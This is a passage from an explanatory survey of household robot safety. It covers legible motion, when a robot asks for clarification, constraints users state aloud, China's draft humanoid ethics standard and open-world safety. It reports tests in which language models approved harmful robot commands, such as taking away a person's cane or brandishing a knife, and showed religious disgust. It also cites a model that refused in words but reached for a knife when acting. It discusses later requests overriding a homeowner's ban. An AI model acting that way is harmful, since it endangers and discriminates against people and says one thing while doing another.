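Sinha and colleagues class both the feeling of being unsafe and the crushed crisps as *misalignment*, behaviour that violates the values of the people affected or of society even when the user means well. They also include offensive gestures, rude remarks and a robot that rolls its eyes at its user. They class the Roomba recording as a security and privacy risk. Misalignment is a useful category for listing risks, but a tester would have to split it up, because a questionnaire that measures fear wouldn't record damage such as crushed crisps.

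### Motion that people can read

Roboticists have made the most progress on movement. A motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalized both ideas mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013).

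Their definitions assume that people expect robots to be efficient. Each movement has a cost C, such as its length, and the most predictable movement is the cheapest one that reaches the goal. For legibility, they model the observer as someone who has seen the first part of the movement and guesses the goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−C(so far) − C*(here to goal)) / exp(−C*(start to goal))

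C* is the lowest possible cost of a route. A goal gets a high probability if the movement so far would be a sensible start toward it. The legibility score is a weighted average of the true goal's probability over the movement. The weight at time t is T − t, where T is the movement's total duration, so early moments count most.

Suppose a robot is reaching across a table to fetch a cup, and a person on the other side wants to know whether to pull their hands back. The gripper starts at the edge of the table. The cup and a knife are both 60 cm ahead of it, with the cup 15 cm to the left and the knife 15 cm to the right. In this example, the model observer compares paths by length, and every 5 cm of detour makes a goal less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7. The table below gives the probability that the observer assigns to the cup on two different paths.

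| Distance moved forward | Straight to the cup | Swinging left first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 62% | 72% |
| 30 cm | 79% | 92% |
| 45 cm | 95% | 98% |

At these three points the weighted average is 73% for the straight path and 83% for the curved one. The curved path is a good deal more legible, but slightly less predictable because it is 1.7 cm longer. A designer could write a specification such as requiring the model observer to assign the true goal a probability of at least 80% by the halfway point, which the curved path meets and the straight path narrowly misses.

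The specification has the same simplifications as the model. With only two possible goals, a wider swing of the arm always scores higher, but a real person would soon wonder what the arm was doing, so the rule also needs a limit on the detour. It also needs a list of possible goals, but a kitchen counter may hold thirty objects, and a guest may not know that half of them are things the robot can use. A more direct test would be to show people a video that stops halfway and ask them to guess the goal, but this would require recruiting people for every new kind of movement.

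Sinha and colleagues report that developers train most robot foundation models for task success rather than for how people perceive the motion. Whether such models can learn to move legibly is, in their view, an open question. They suggest that a model that produces text or video could also explain what it is about to do, but they describe robots whose stated plan and actual behaviour disagree. If a robot announces that it is fetching the cup and then reaches for the knife, the announcement has put the person at greater risk by leading them to relax. A check on explanations would have to compare each announcement with the movement that followed.

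### Asking which bowl

Sometimes the robot can't tell what a person intends, as when someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner that asks a question in such cases and sets a measurable standard for when to ask.

A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence. Because language models can have high confidence in wrong answers, Ren and colleagues apply conformal calibration to these probabilities, as Mootz and colleagues did for latent safety filters.

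To calibrate the planner, the researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example, they compute 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For a target of 85%, the basic recipe sets q to the 341st smallest of these results, since 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. In a new situation, the planner keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

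With q = 0.9, the planner would keep any option with a confidence of 10% or more. At 60% for the plastic bowl and 25% for the metal one, both stay and the robot asks. At 94% and 3%, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. The guarantee is

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted error rate, here 15%. It holds because a new situation from the same source as the 400 examples is equally likely to land anywhere in their ranking. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. Ren and colleagues also tighten the threshold a little, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn. For chores with several steps, they rank each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole chore.

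They tested KnowNo on real robots with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Task | Target | Correct plans when the robot could ask | Correct plans without asking | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food to a person's taste | 75% | 76% | 41% | 92% |
| Counter and bin tasks in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 62% | 67% |

The rates of correct plans are close to their targets, as the theory predicts. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because the gripper can fail even when the plan is correct. Ren and colleagues list this among the limits of the guarantee, which doesn't cover errors in carrying out a plan or objects that the perception system missed.

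An 85% guarantee also allows the wrong plan in about one situation in seven. Because the guarantee is an average over all situations, the errors could be concentrated in the dangerous ones. For example, a robot could sort every apple correctly and still microwave the metal bowl. A household could require 99% instead, but the robot would then keep more options and ask more often, and it already asked in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The theorem assumes that the person answers faithfully, but someone who has answered forty questions in a morning may start saying "yes" to all of them.

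A newer model should need fewer questions to reach the same target. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which made worse use of the multiple-choice format, the plans stayed at 87% correct but the rate of questions rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee still holds after a change of model if someone repeats the calibration. A change in the household is harder to handle, because an event such as the arrival of a baby would make many of the calibration examples out of date. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, and Ren and colleagues imagine that a home robot would collect them from its user.

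KnowNo mainly protects the user's intent. If the user looks at both bowls and picks the metal one, the robot may start a fire even though it asked and obeyed correctly, so another component has to catch the hazard.

### Constraints the user speaks aloud

People also have wishes that no question from the robot would bring up, such as keeping its wheels off an expensive rug. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the user state such wishes while the robot is moving. For example, when the user says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", OWLv2, an object detector that accepts free text, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image. The software uses depth readings to place the box on the floor plan, adds that patch of floor to the failure set, and recomputes the unsafe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.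 It starts from the previous solution, most of which stays valid when one patch changes, so the update is much faster than a fresh calculation.

The researchers tested this in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot facing real caution tape. In all three scenes, only the robot with the language-informed filter avoided both the ordinary obstacles and the area the user had named. A planner that received the same spoken constraint but had no safety filter failed every time, either by hitting something or by driving into the forbidden area. Avoiding the tape took longer, with the robot reaching the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for one that drove through it. Each method was run only once per scene, so the results show that the approach can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

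The user's choice of words greatly changed the constraint. When the user said "floor mat and weights", the forbidden region was 0.83 times its true size. When the user said "exercise station", the region was about four times too large and covered most of the room. The wording hardly mattered for the rug in the hallway. A person who says "exercise station" can't know that the robot now treats most of the living room as off limits unless it shows them the map.

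The delay before a new rule takes effect also matters. In one test, the update took 3 seconds and the simulated robot's top speed was 1 m/s, so it could travel up to 3 m in that time. When the command came late, the robot entered the forbidden area and then left as fast as it could. Someone who sees a wheel about to roll over a toddler's fingers needs a stop button, because a new constraint may take effect too late.

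The update rule of Santos and colleagues only adds to the failure set, so a workout area stays forbidden after the workout. A household would need a way to withdraw rules and some agreement about who may do so. The filter also treats the rug as it treats a wall. This lets an engineer put a preference and a collision into one calculation, but it hides which should take priority if the only escape route from a falling bookcase crosses the rug.

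### Whether to approach at all

Meng and Cruz (2026) argue in *Initiation Safety* that safety research overlooks whether a robot should make its first move towards a person. A guest on the phone, for example, may not want anything from the robot. The paper focuses on actions that are hard to take back, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space. A collision filter allows all of these if the robot moves gently. Meng and Cruz think guardrails that check a plan come too late, because they assess how the robot carries out an encounter it has already decided to begin.

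Many robots greet people when an *engagement score*, computed from cues such as gaze and approach, passes a threshold. Meng and Cruz object that this score measures how receptive someone seems, not whether they consent. In their alternative for the humanoid robot ARI, PAS ("probe, authorize, speak"), the robot gathers evidence through small, reversible movements before speaking.

| Level | What the person does | What the robot may do |
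|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is nearby | Stay still |
| 1 | Makes brief eye contact | Turn its head towards them |
| 2 | Keeps paying attention and doesn't walk away | Turn its body towards them |
| 3 | Stays for several seconds | Keep facing them |

The software updates the score and the level ten times a second, and the level falls again if the person looks away. The robot may start speaking only if the level is at least 2 and the score is above a threshold, which the operator can set to make the robot bolder or more cautious. This is a proper specification because an inspector could check the log to see whether the robot ever spoke at level 1.

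There is much less evidence that it is the right specification. Meng and Cruz replayed one recorded encounter at a doorway. The plain threshold triggered a greeting after about 3 seconds, and PAS waited about 10. They propose a user study to compare the policies but have not run it, so nobody knows whether people like the longer wait. Some people might find a humanoid that silently turns to face them for several seconds more unsettling than one that says hello.

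The paper also suggests logging the margin between score and threshold at the first word. In the replay, that margin was 0.03 for PAS and 0.06 for the plain threshold. The policy that Meng and Cruz consider riskier had the better margin, so the margin can't measure safety by itself.

A robot can also be wrong to keep quiet. If someone is about to lean on a hot stove, it should shout at once, whatever level the person has reached. The gate would therefore need an exception for warnings, and deciding what deserves a warning is again a question of decision safety. Meng and Cruz leave open who should decide how early the robot offers help. They note that a user at home may want early offers, while a clinic would want the robot to wait.

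### Personal characteristics and harmful requests

A robot may be polite to everyone and still treat some people worse than others. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes tests by Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues at three universities. The researchers gave language models everyday robot scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home. Some scenarios included personal information such as gender, nationality or religion. In others, the researchers asked openly or indirectly for physical harm, abuse or crime. They based these requests on research and on FBI reports about abuse through technology, such as stalking with tracking tags.

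Every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved an order to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who use such aids compare taking one away to breaking their leg. Several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers, photograph someone in the shower without consent or steal credit card details. One proposed that the robot's face should show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

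Rating a task "feasible" is different from rating it "acceptable". A "feasible" rating for the knife threat may only mean that a robot arm can hold a knife, but a planner that filters tasks by feasibility would still let the threat through. The tests also examined what the models wrote, and a robot might have failed to carry it out. Neither caveat much reduces the concern about taking the cane, because the action is easy, gentle and slow, and a collision filter would allow it.

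The university's announcement doesn't name the models. They date from 2025 or earlier, making them several generations old by December 2026, so a buyer can't use the results to predict how a current robot would respond. Other tests, such as those of RoboGuard and the 2026 LEASH study, partly overlap with this work, but they were about dangerous actions. HazardArena has a category for privacy but none for discrimination, so a model could score well on it and still treat a Muslim guest with disgust.

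Fair treatment can be specified as a paired test. The tester keeps the room and the request the same, changes only the person's stated religion or nationality, and compares whether the robot helps, how close it comes, and how long the person waits. To detect reliably that a robot helps one group 95% of the time and another 90%, a tester needs roughly 435 trials per group. Running all 870 trials is quick with a language model that answers in text, but slow with a robot arm that has to hand over a cup each time.

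A robot should treat people differently based on some characteristics. For example, it should keep a hot pan farther from a toddler than from an adult, leave more room for a wheelchair, and withhold peanuts only from a guest who is allergic to them. Someone therefore has to specify which characteristics may affect which decisions. A robot can also protect people unequally even when its language model's output is unbiased. If the person detector misses people in wheelchairs more often than people on foot, the 0.3 m rule protects them less, and testing the language model would not reveal the problem.

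Hundt and colleagues want independent certification, as in aviation or medicine, and they warn against letting a language model alone control a robot in caregiving or home assistance. In the cane example, a separate check would help only if someone had given it a rule about canes.

### China's planned ethics standard

Regulators have begun to write constraints of this kind. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a standard on humanoid ethics for robots that work close to people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. 周 and 张, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, list its main provisions on interaction. The table shows these provisions alongside what an inspector could test and what the drafters would still have to settle.

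| Planned provision | What an inspector could test | What needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while switched on | Whether the signal is always present | What signal works for someone who is blind or has dementia |
| The user must actively confirm intimate physical contact | Whether the robot waits for confirmation | Which contact is intimate, and who confirms for a person who can't |
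| One press turns off the emotional mode | Whether one press does it | Which behaviour belongs to the mode |
| Limits on excessive emotional companionship | Nothing yet | How much is excessive |
| No inducing users to become emotionally dependent | Certain scripts, such as pleading with a user not to leave | Whether intent or effect counts |

The provisions about the user's state of mind are harder to test than those about the machine. A tester can check whether a switch works, but dependence develops over months, and a widower who talks to a robot every evening may be dependent, less lonely, or both. The consent rule could also conflict with care work. A robot that lifts people out of bed touches them closely many times a day, and could drop someone if it stops for confirmation halfway through a lift.

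The plan also covers data. Robots would need informed consent, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data. They would have to delete data within set times, and any data on a scrapped robot would have to be destroyed beyond recovery. These rules address harms that the victim may never notice, like the Roomba recording. Every robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, explains that the code should let investigators trace an ethical incident to whoever is responsible. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, so they will have a say in what counts as "excessive".

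None of this is law yet. The ministry opened a comment period from 3 to 9 December on its plan to write the standard, and there is no finished text with clauses and test methods. If the ministry completes the standard, it will be mandatory, unlike most of the ISO documents that robot makers follow. The plan is part of a larger programme. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft guideline from August aims for at least 100 standards by 2028, on subjects that include ethical requirements and social-impact assessments.

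China's science ministry released guidelines on the ethics of robot research and development two days earlier. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry prominent markers and must not imitate human identity in ways that could mislead people. Developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. The guidelines also call for ways to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation manually. They name the groups most at risk, whereas the planned standard, as Xinhua describes it, sets the same limits on companionship for everyone.

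### Should a feeling count as safety?

Many engineers would keep all this out of a safety standard because perceived safety is subjective and changes with habit. A robot that frightens a family in its first week may bore them by the sixth month without having changed, so the test result would depend on how long they had lived with it. A manufacturer could also pass by making the robot charming. A warm voice and large eyes may raise comfort ratings without making the robot any safer, and the requirement would then reward the false trust it was supposed to prevent. The Chinese drafters' concern about dependence supports this objection, since the user who feels most at ease may be the one at risk.

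Subjectivity alone is a weak reason to exclude a human response from safety requirements. The pressure limits for collaborative robots are also based on what volunteers reported feeling, and researchers could similarly measure how fast an arm can approach before most people flinch. Habituation is a more serious problem. The threshold drifts over weeks as people get used to the robot, so a single laboratory test can't set it permanently. A limit set for newcomers would make the robot needlessly slow for people who have lived with it for a year.

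Defenders of the requirement reply that misplaced trust causes physical accidents. A person who trusts the robot too much may leave a hand in its path, while one who trusts it too little may grab its arm or hit the emergency stop while it is holding a hot pan. Because trust affects how people behave around the robot, they argue, even an engineer who counts only physical injuries has to consider it. This mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how many accidents it causes.

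However, the reply supports a requirement other than comfort, which is that users' trust should match the robot's reliability. That match prevents the accident, and a tester can measure how far off it is. The tester asks users how many of the next 100 drinks the robot will spill, then counts the spills. If users expect one spill and the robot spills six, it fails, however much they like it. A charming voice would make this result worse by raising expectations without reducing spills. The tester can repeat the test in the sixth month with a family that has grown used to the robot.

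Even attentive users will find it hard to judge how often a robot fails. Someone who has watched forty deliveries without a spill still can't rule out a failure rate of 7%, and few people would guess a figure that high. Comparing users' expectations with the true failure rate also works only for failures common enough to count. No one knows the true rate at which a robot scalds children, so a parent's expectation can't be checked against it. For such rare harms, the designer has to assume that people will trust the robot too much, and make it keep hot drinks away from them even when they no longer bother to move out of the way.

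## Household robots in unfamiliar situations

A rule that keeps hot drinks away from children works only if the robot recognises that the drink is hot and that the person approaching is a child. In a home, both will sometimes appear in ways the robot's designers didn't expect. A flask may look like a vase, or a neighbour's toddler may be hiding under a blanket. Robotics researchers use the term *open-world deployment* for using robots where nobody can list the tasks, objects and situations in advance.

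One response is to add each of these surprises to the hazard log. Tsai and colleagues argue that the open world also changes what "safe" has to mean. They ask not only whether a robot can do a known task safely, as a factory engineer would, but whether it stays safe in situations it has never encountered, including when it can't do the task. They call this *open-world safety*. Under this definition, what a robot does after it gets confused, gives up or switches to another chore matters as much as what it does when things go well.

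### More situations than anyone can list

Even a very simple task can involve many different scenarios. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots driving through a kitchen past a single obstacle. They used 18 obstacles, seven routes and five kitchen layouts to create 625 scenarios.

A real home has far more, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose it contains 200 movable objects, and the robot does 20 kinds of chore while holding one object near one other. Five people and pets may each be in the room or out of it. The number of combinations is

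200 × 199 × 20 × 2⁵ ≈ 25.5 million

Testing every combination at one test a minute, day and night, would take 48 years. If the held object can also be hot or cold, full or empty, and wet or dry, there are eight times as many combinations, and testing them all would take 388 years.

This calculation overstates the difficulty in one respect, because most of the combinations are harmless and a single rule such as "no liquids over electronics" covers thousands of the others. But listing rules isn't enough, because designers can't write a rule about a factor they never considered. The calculation also varies only the factors that somebody thought to include, and it leaves out others, such as whether a lamp's cord runs through the handle of a jug.

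Rare situations also add up. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are 10,000 different dangerous situations and that each turns up once in a million chores. Together they make up 1% of chores, so a robot that does 30 chores a day meets one about every three days. A trial of 1,000 ordinary chores would include only about ten of the 10,000 situations. Kim and colleagues argue that rare but critical failures dominate the overall risk in such settings. This is partly because engineers find and fix the common failures first.

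The right constraint can also change while the robot is working. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a robot may need to move through a hallway differently when the hallway is crowded or there is an emergency. Similarly, a clearance of 0.3 m may suit a cup of cold water, but if someone tops up the cup from the kettle, that clearance no longer protects people from a scald, even though the designer's rule was originally correct and the robot still follows it.

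### The lamp, the cloth and the sudden stop

Tsai and colleagues use three thought experiments to show how a robot can obey a constraint and still cause harm. They have not run any of them on a robot.

| Thought experiment | Safety requirement | Constraint the robot obeys | How harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher | Don't damage the pitcher | Keep the arm clear of the pitcher | The cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table |
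| The robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and another task interrupts the rinsing | Don't spread the paint | Use only cloths that the task record lists as clean | The record is wrong, and the robot wipes paint onto a light-coloured chair |
| A person steps into the robot's path during a delivery | Don't hit the person or spill on them | Use the usual emergency stop | The stop is safe with an empty container but throws water from a full one |

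In the lamp case, the arm never touches the pitcher, so a collision filter would record no violation. Possible causes include missing the cord, which is a failure of grounding, and recognising the cord but failing to predict that pulling the lamp would move the pitcher.

If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues propose that it look from another angle or ask the user. If it still can't tell, it should choose a movement that is safe either way or leave the lamp alone. Homes have many half-hidden cords, and a robot that investigated all of them would get little done. Under the proposal, the robot therefore gathers more evidence only when the answer could change which action is safe.

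In the cloth case, a temporal monitor like the one for the knife would apply the rule correctly to a false record. Because the cloth is folded, its appearance doesn't show whether it is clean either. Tsai and colleagues propose an *evidence-gated safety memory*, which stores the object a restriction applies to, the evidence for its current status and the evidence that would end it. Starting to rinse, finishing the rinse and having a clean cloth would be separate entries. Ordinary robot memory may discard a fact once the current task no longer needs it, but the paint matters again as soon as the robot picks up the cloth for another job. The record also has to stay linked to the right cloth when a similar one is beside it.

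A stained chair is a minor harm, but the same mistake with a cloth that had wiped up oven cleaner could injure someone.

### Protection validity and protection viability

Tsai and colleagues describe these failures using two properties. *Protection validity* means that the robot's active constraints still express the safety requirement, given the current situation and what has happened so far. *Protection viability* means that the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints. The lamp and cloth cases are failures of validity. The sudden stop is mainly a failure of viability, because by the time the robot brakes, it may have no response that avoids both the collision and the spill.

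Viability is similar to staying outside the unsafe set, but it also requires the robot to notice when a heavier load, a slippery floor or a crowded room has changed the boundary of that set.

A safety filter does not check whether a constraint is valid, so it can enforce the wrong one perfectly, as CORE's did when the model missed the wet-floor sign. Evidence that a constraint is wrong must come from another source, such as another camera angle, a thermometer or a person. Testers can look for this problem with matched trials. In the lamp example, Tsai and colleagues suggest keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same and changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that makes the same movement in both trials has probably not taken the cord into account.

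The two properties can also interfere with each other. Suppose the robot notices the cord only once it is taut. The corrected constraint is now valid, but the usual response, an abrupt stop, may no longer work because it leaves the cord under tension. The robot may have to move the lamp back towards the pitcher, which a simple clearance rule would discourage.

At any single moment, validity is largely the same as having the right specification, and viability is largely the same as reachability. The terms are more useful for describing an afternoon of chores, during which a robot can start with the right constraint and a working fallback, then lose either one without any component breaking.

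### Stopping with a full container

Some physical evidence supports the third thought experiment. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of emergency stops by Hynninen and Kyrki, in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and the water's surface tilted by 22.3°. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop lasted 0.87 seconds and the surface tilted by only 5.3°. These figures come from the April 2026 version of the study.

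In that experiment, the arm moved an 8 cm wide container along a looping path. The researchers triggered the stop after two thirds of a second, when the arm was near its top speed of roughly half a metre per second. Both controllers had the same penalty for jerky movement, so the difference came from modelling the liquid. Without the model, the water climbed 16 mm up the side of the container. With the model, the tilt reached 5.3°, which corresponds to a climb of less than 4 mm but slightly exceeds the 5° limit.

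They also gave the controller a wrong description of the liquid. The controller models the water as a pendulum whose length depends on the container. When they set the length 50% too long, the tilt reached 8.1°. When they set it 50% too short, the tilt was only 1.8°, but the stop took 0.99 seconds. A robot that picks up a different mug without updating its model could make either error. Setting the length too short is the more cautious error, but it makes the robot slower to stop.

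The extra time was only 0.14 seconds for an arm that was slow and fixed in place, but it can be much longer for the household robot that brakes at 2 m/s². To keep the water's surface within 5° of horizontal during steady braking, an upright container must slow down no faster than g × tan 5°, or about 0.86 m/s². The table applies this illustrative limit to a robot moving at 2 m/s that has to stop 0.3 m short of a person.

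| Container | Braking | Stopping distance | Distance from the person at which braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 m/s² | 1.00 m | 1.30 m |
| Full | 0.86 m/s² | 2.33 m | 2.63 m |

If someone steps out 1.5 m ahead, the robot can stop in time with an empty container, but with a full one it has to break at least one of its constraints. Tsai and colleagues would have it put avoiding the person ahead of limiting the spill. That order makes sense for cold water, but if the container holds boiling soup, a gentle bump might hurt the person less than a spill would.

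The calculation is simplified and could be wrong in either direction. Water sloshes further when braking starts suddenly, so the robot might need even more room. But an arm can tilt the container backwards as it slows down, as a waiter does, and stop sooner without a spill. Either way, the robot would have to know before the person appears that the container is full.

### The hot pan and the approaching child

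Kim and colleagues' example of the hot pan and the child, in which the required distance grows from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, shows how a change of meaning can become a change of speed. They give no speeds, but the braking formula for safety filters supplies them. For a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² with a person standing 1.5 m ahead, the 0.3 m distance gave a limit of 2.19 m/s. With the hot pan, the limit becomes

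v ≤ √(2 · 2 · (1.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 1.41 m/s

The judgement that a hot pan is dangerous near a child has become a speed limit about a third lower than before, which a filter can check many times a second.

A robot moving at 2 m/s satisfies the collision limit, but it exceeds the limit for hot objects as soon as the system recognises that the pan is hot. Even with full braking, it will stop only 0.5 m from the child. The larger distance is the right constraint, but the system applies it too late for the robot to comply.

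The child is also moving. If they walk towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot's speed limit falls to 1.0 m/s, because the gap shrinks while the robot brakes. After the robot stops, the child keeps walking and crosses the remaining metre in two seconds, so the robot can't preserve the distance by standing still.

Freezing may be worse than continuing. A robot that rejects its plan and freezes 1.5 m from the child is still holding the pan when the child arrives three seconds later. Kim and colleagues propose that the robot instead go around the child and put the pan down, which may remove the hazard before the child can reach it. They would allow this only if the filter can confirm that the robot can maintain the separation throughout.

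Freezing is still sometimes the better choice, because a robot that has lost sight of the child could turn straight into them. But stopping isn't enough, since someone still has to deal with the pan. Kim and colleagues' system rejects the plan or asks a person for help when it can't maintain the distance. While waiting, the robot would also need a safer way to hold the pan, such as lifting it out of the child's reach, and a way to warn the child.

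It is uncertain whether current models would convert "hot pan near a child" into a distance by themselves. Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models, along with eight vision-language models that planned the robot's route, by comparing trials in which only the obstacle changed, for instance from a rubbish bin to a baby. A careful robot should pass the baby more slowly and with more room. The models could tell which obstacles called for more care, but the robots did not consistently adjust their clearance and speed, even when the prompt explicitly asked for safe behaviour.

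Results improved when a vision-language model chose the motion settings in a separate step before writing the navigation program, which supports Kim and colleagues' idea of making the conversion explicit. Bae and colleagues tested only compact models that could run on a robot, so larger ones may do better. But *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a similar gap in a frontier model, which said it would not put a knife in a children's toy basket, then reached for the knife when controlling a robot arm.

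### Failing a task safely

A robot that leaves the lamp alone fails its task but protects the pitcher. Tsai and colleagues call this *safe non-completion*. It includes leaving the task safely, so refusing or cancelling isn't enough if the robot is already moving or holding something. If a new request arrives while the robot is carrying a hot drink, it must first put the drink somewhere stable and out of reach, because it is still responsible for the drink after the original task ends.

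A completion rate can't separate a safe failure from a dangerous one, so an evaluation has to record two results for each trial.

| | Requirement held | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The drink arrives and nobody gets wet | The drink arrives after some of it splashed the dog |
| Task not completed | The robot puts the drink down safely and asks for help | The robot gives up and drops the drink |

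Figure's 56% completion rate covers only the top row. The other 44% might include harmless failures, such as towels left neatly on a chair, as well as harmful ones, such as broken plates.

If safely leaving a task unfinished counted as a success, a robot that never moves would also be rewarded. Tsai and colleagues therefore want evaluators to separate safe non-completion from unnecessary refusal. To do this, evaluators need to know whether the robot could have done the task safely, which is easy to establish for a standard test but hard for a new situation in someone's home.

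### Who may change or release a requirement

A safety requirement that lasts beyond a single task needs rules about who can end it. A homeowner's ban on entering the study, a guest's request for scissors, a warning label and the robot's own tentative inference may all reach the model as text, but Tsai and colleagues argue that they should not have equal authority. Most vision-language-action models have no protected place for a safety requirement, so putting the ban at the top of the prompt wouldn't by itself stop a later request from overriding it.

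One proposal is to give the model the task and the safety requirement as separate inputs. The requirement would state the outcome to protect, who set it and how far others may change it, and a component outside the model would check any attempt to change it. A guest may legitimately ask the robot to fetch scissors from the study, but the request doesn't lift the homeowner's ban. Similarly, a warning label can alert the robot to a hazard without changing its rules. A requirement ends only when an authorised person changes it or physical evidence shows that it no longer applies, as when the robot has checked that the cloth is clean.

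Exceptions have to stay narrow. Letting the robot into the study for ten minutes should not weaken the homeowner's rule about hot drinks. It isn't known whether a model would keep the two inputs distinct after further training or during a long series of instructions.

Ownership is also an imperfect basis for authority. A homeowner can reasonably decide which rooms the robot may enter, but shouldn't be able to waive a guest's protection from scalding. And if a guest shouts that there is a fire in the study with a child inside, the robot shouldn't wait for the homeowner's permission to enter. A workable scheme would need some requirements that nobody in the household can switch off, and would need to let anyone override the rest in some emergencies.

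### Searching for unlisted failures

Since nobody can test every combination, Tsai and colleagues suggest adapting *directed fuzz testing* from software engineering. A simulator starts with an ordinary chore or a real accident and changes something, such as the temperature of a glass, the grip of the floor or what the robot touched an hour earlier. It keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to causing harm or leave it with fewer safe responses, then alters those cases again. Researchers would later repeat the most revealing cases in a physical test arena with harmless stand-ins, which for the sudden stop could be water and a padded moving obstacle.

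Many robot tests reset the room before each task, which hides failures like the one with the cloth. Tsai and colleagues want some tests to continue from whatever state the previous task left behind.

Robots also need sensors for the properties that matter for safety. The simulator behind the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for household robot policies, can represent the temperature of objects, but the competing policies receive only colour images, depth and information about the robot's own body. A heat sensor could supply the missing temperature information more reliably than a better language model.

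Directed testing uses limited time much better than random trials do, but it can vary only what the simulator represents. For example, a simulator that treats lamps as rigid objects without cords will never produce the accident with the pitcher.

### Delay, and harm that remains

Tsai and colleagues present a research agenda without new experiments, and Kim and colleagues propose an architecture illustrated with examples. Neither paper shows that a robot with these safeguards would injure fewer people. Tsai and colleagues also assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to take a safe action, but ensuring those conditions is much of the purpose of viability.

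Time may be the hardest of these to guarantee. Suppose a model takes one second to recognise that the pan is hot, and the robot keeps moving at the same speed until then. With the child standing 1.5 m away, the robot can move at no more than 0.45 m/s if it is to keep the 1.0 m distance, compared with 1.41 m/s if recognition were instant. Faster motor commands don't help if the robot is acting on an old interpretation of the scene. Kim and colleagues suggest that the filter apply cautious limits while the slower model finishes. This is sensible, but it would frequently slow down a robot that often meets unfamiliar objects.

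Predicting hazards can recover some of that time. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combined a vision-language model that updates its predictions about once a second with a filter that runs every 0.02 seconds. In one simulated trial, a four-legged robot approaching a loose ceiling fixture began braking almost three seconds before the fixture came off. With a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles, the robot walked underneath and was hit.

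Across falling fixtures, collapsing stacks and toppling dominoes, the robot with predictions avoided collisions in 99.3% of 150 episodes, compared with 43.3% for a filter that had the same braking manoeuvre but no predictions. Stopping safely counted as a success even if the robot never reached its goal. The method covers only objects on a list supplied in advance, and it assumes that their motion doesn't depend on what the robot does, so it would not cover the lamp case, where the robot itself pulls the pitcher down.

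Some failures give no warning, such as a gripper losing power while it holds a bottle of hot water. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) have the robot plan as if such a failure could happen at any moment. For each position, the planner multiplies the probability that the failure would harm someone or something by the severity of that harm, then weighs the result against the drawbacks of a longer or more awkward movement.

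In a simple example, a dropped bottle would splash a passer-by with a probability of 0.4 if the robot carried it on the near side and 0.05 on the far side. A splash of hot water has a severity of 10, a splash of cold water has a severity of 1, and the effort of switching sides counts as 1 on the same scale. For hot water, switching lowers the expected harm from 4 to 0.5, which justifies the effort. For cold water, switching lowers the expected harm only from 0.4 to 0.05, so the robot keeps the bottle on the near side. These numbers are illustrative, and in a real planner somebody would have to decide how much inconvenience to accept to avoid a burn. Nguyen and colleagues have so far studied the approach in simulation.

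Carrying the bottle on the far side makes an injury less likely but doesn't rule it out. Designers could also forbid the robot to carry hot liquids, which may be best for early models, but people will want help with cooking. Kojima and colleagues therefore include the period after an accident in their account of physical safety. They suggest that ordinary robots, not only rescue robots, should be able to check for signs of life, call an ambulance and stop bleeding with a bandage. Someone who lives alone may have to rely on the robot that scalded them to call for help.

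## Competing definitions of safety for general-purpose robots

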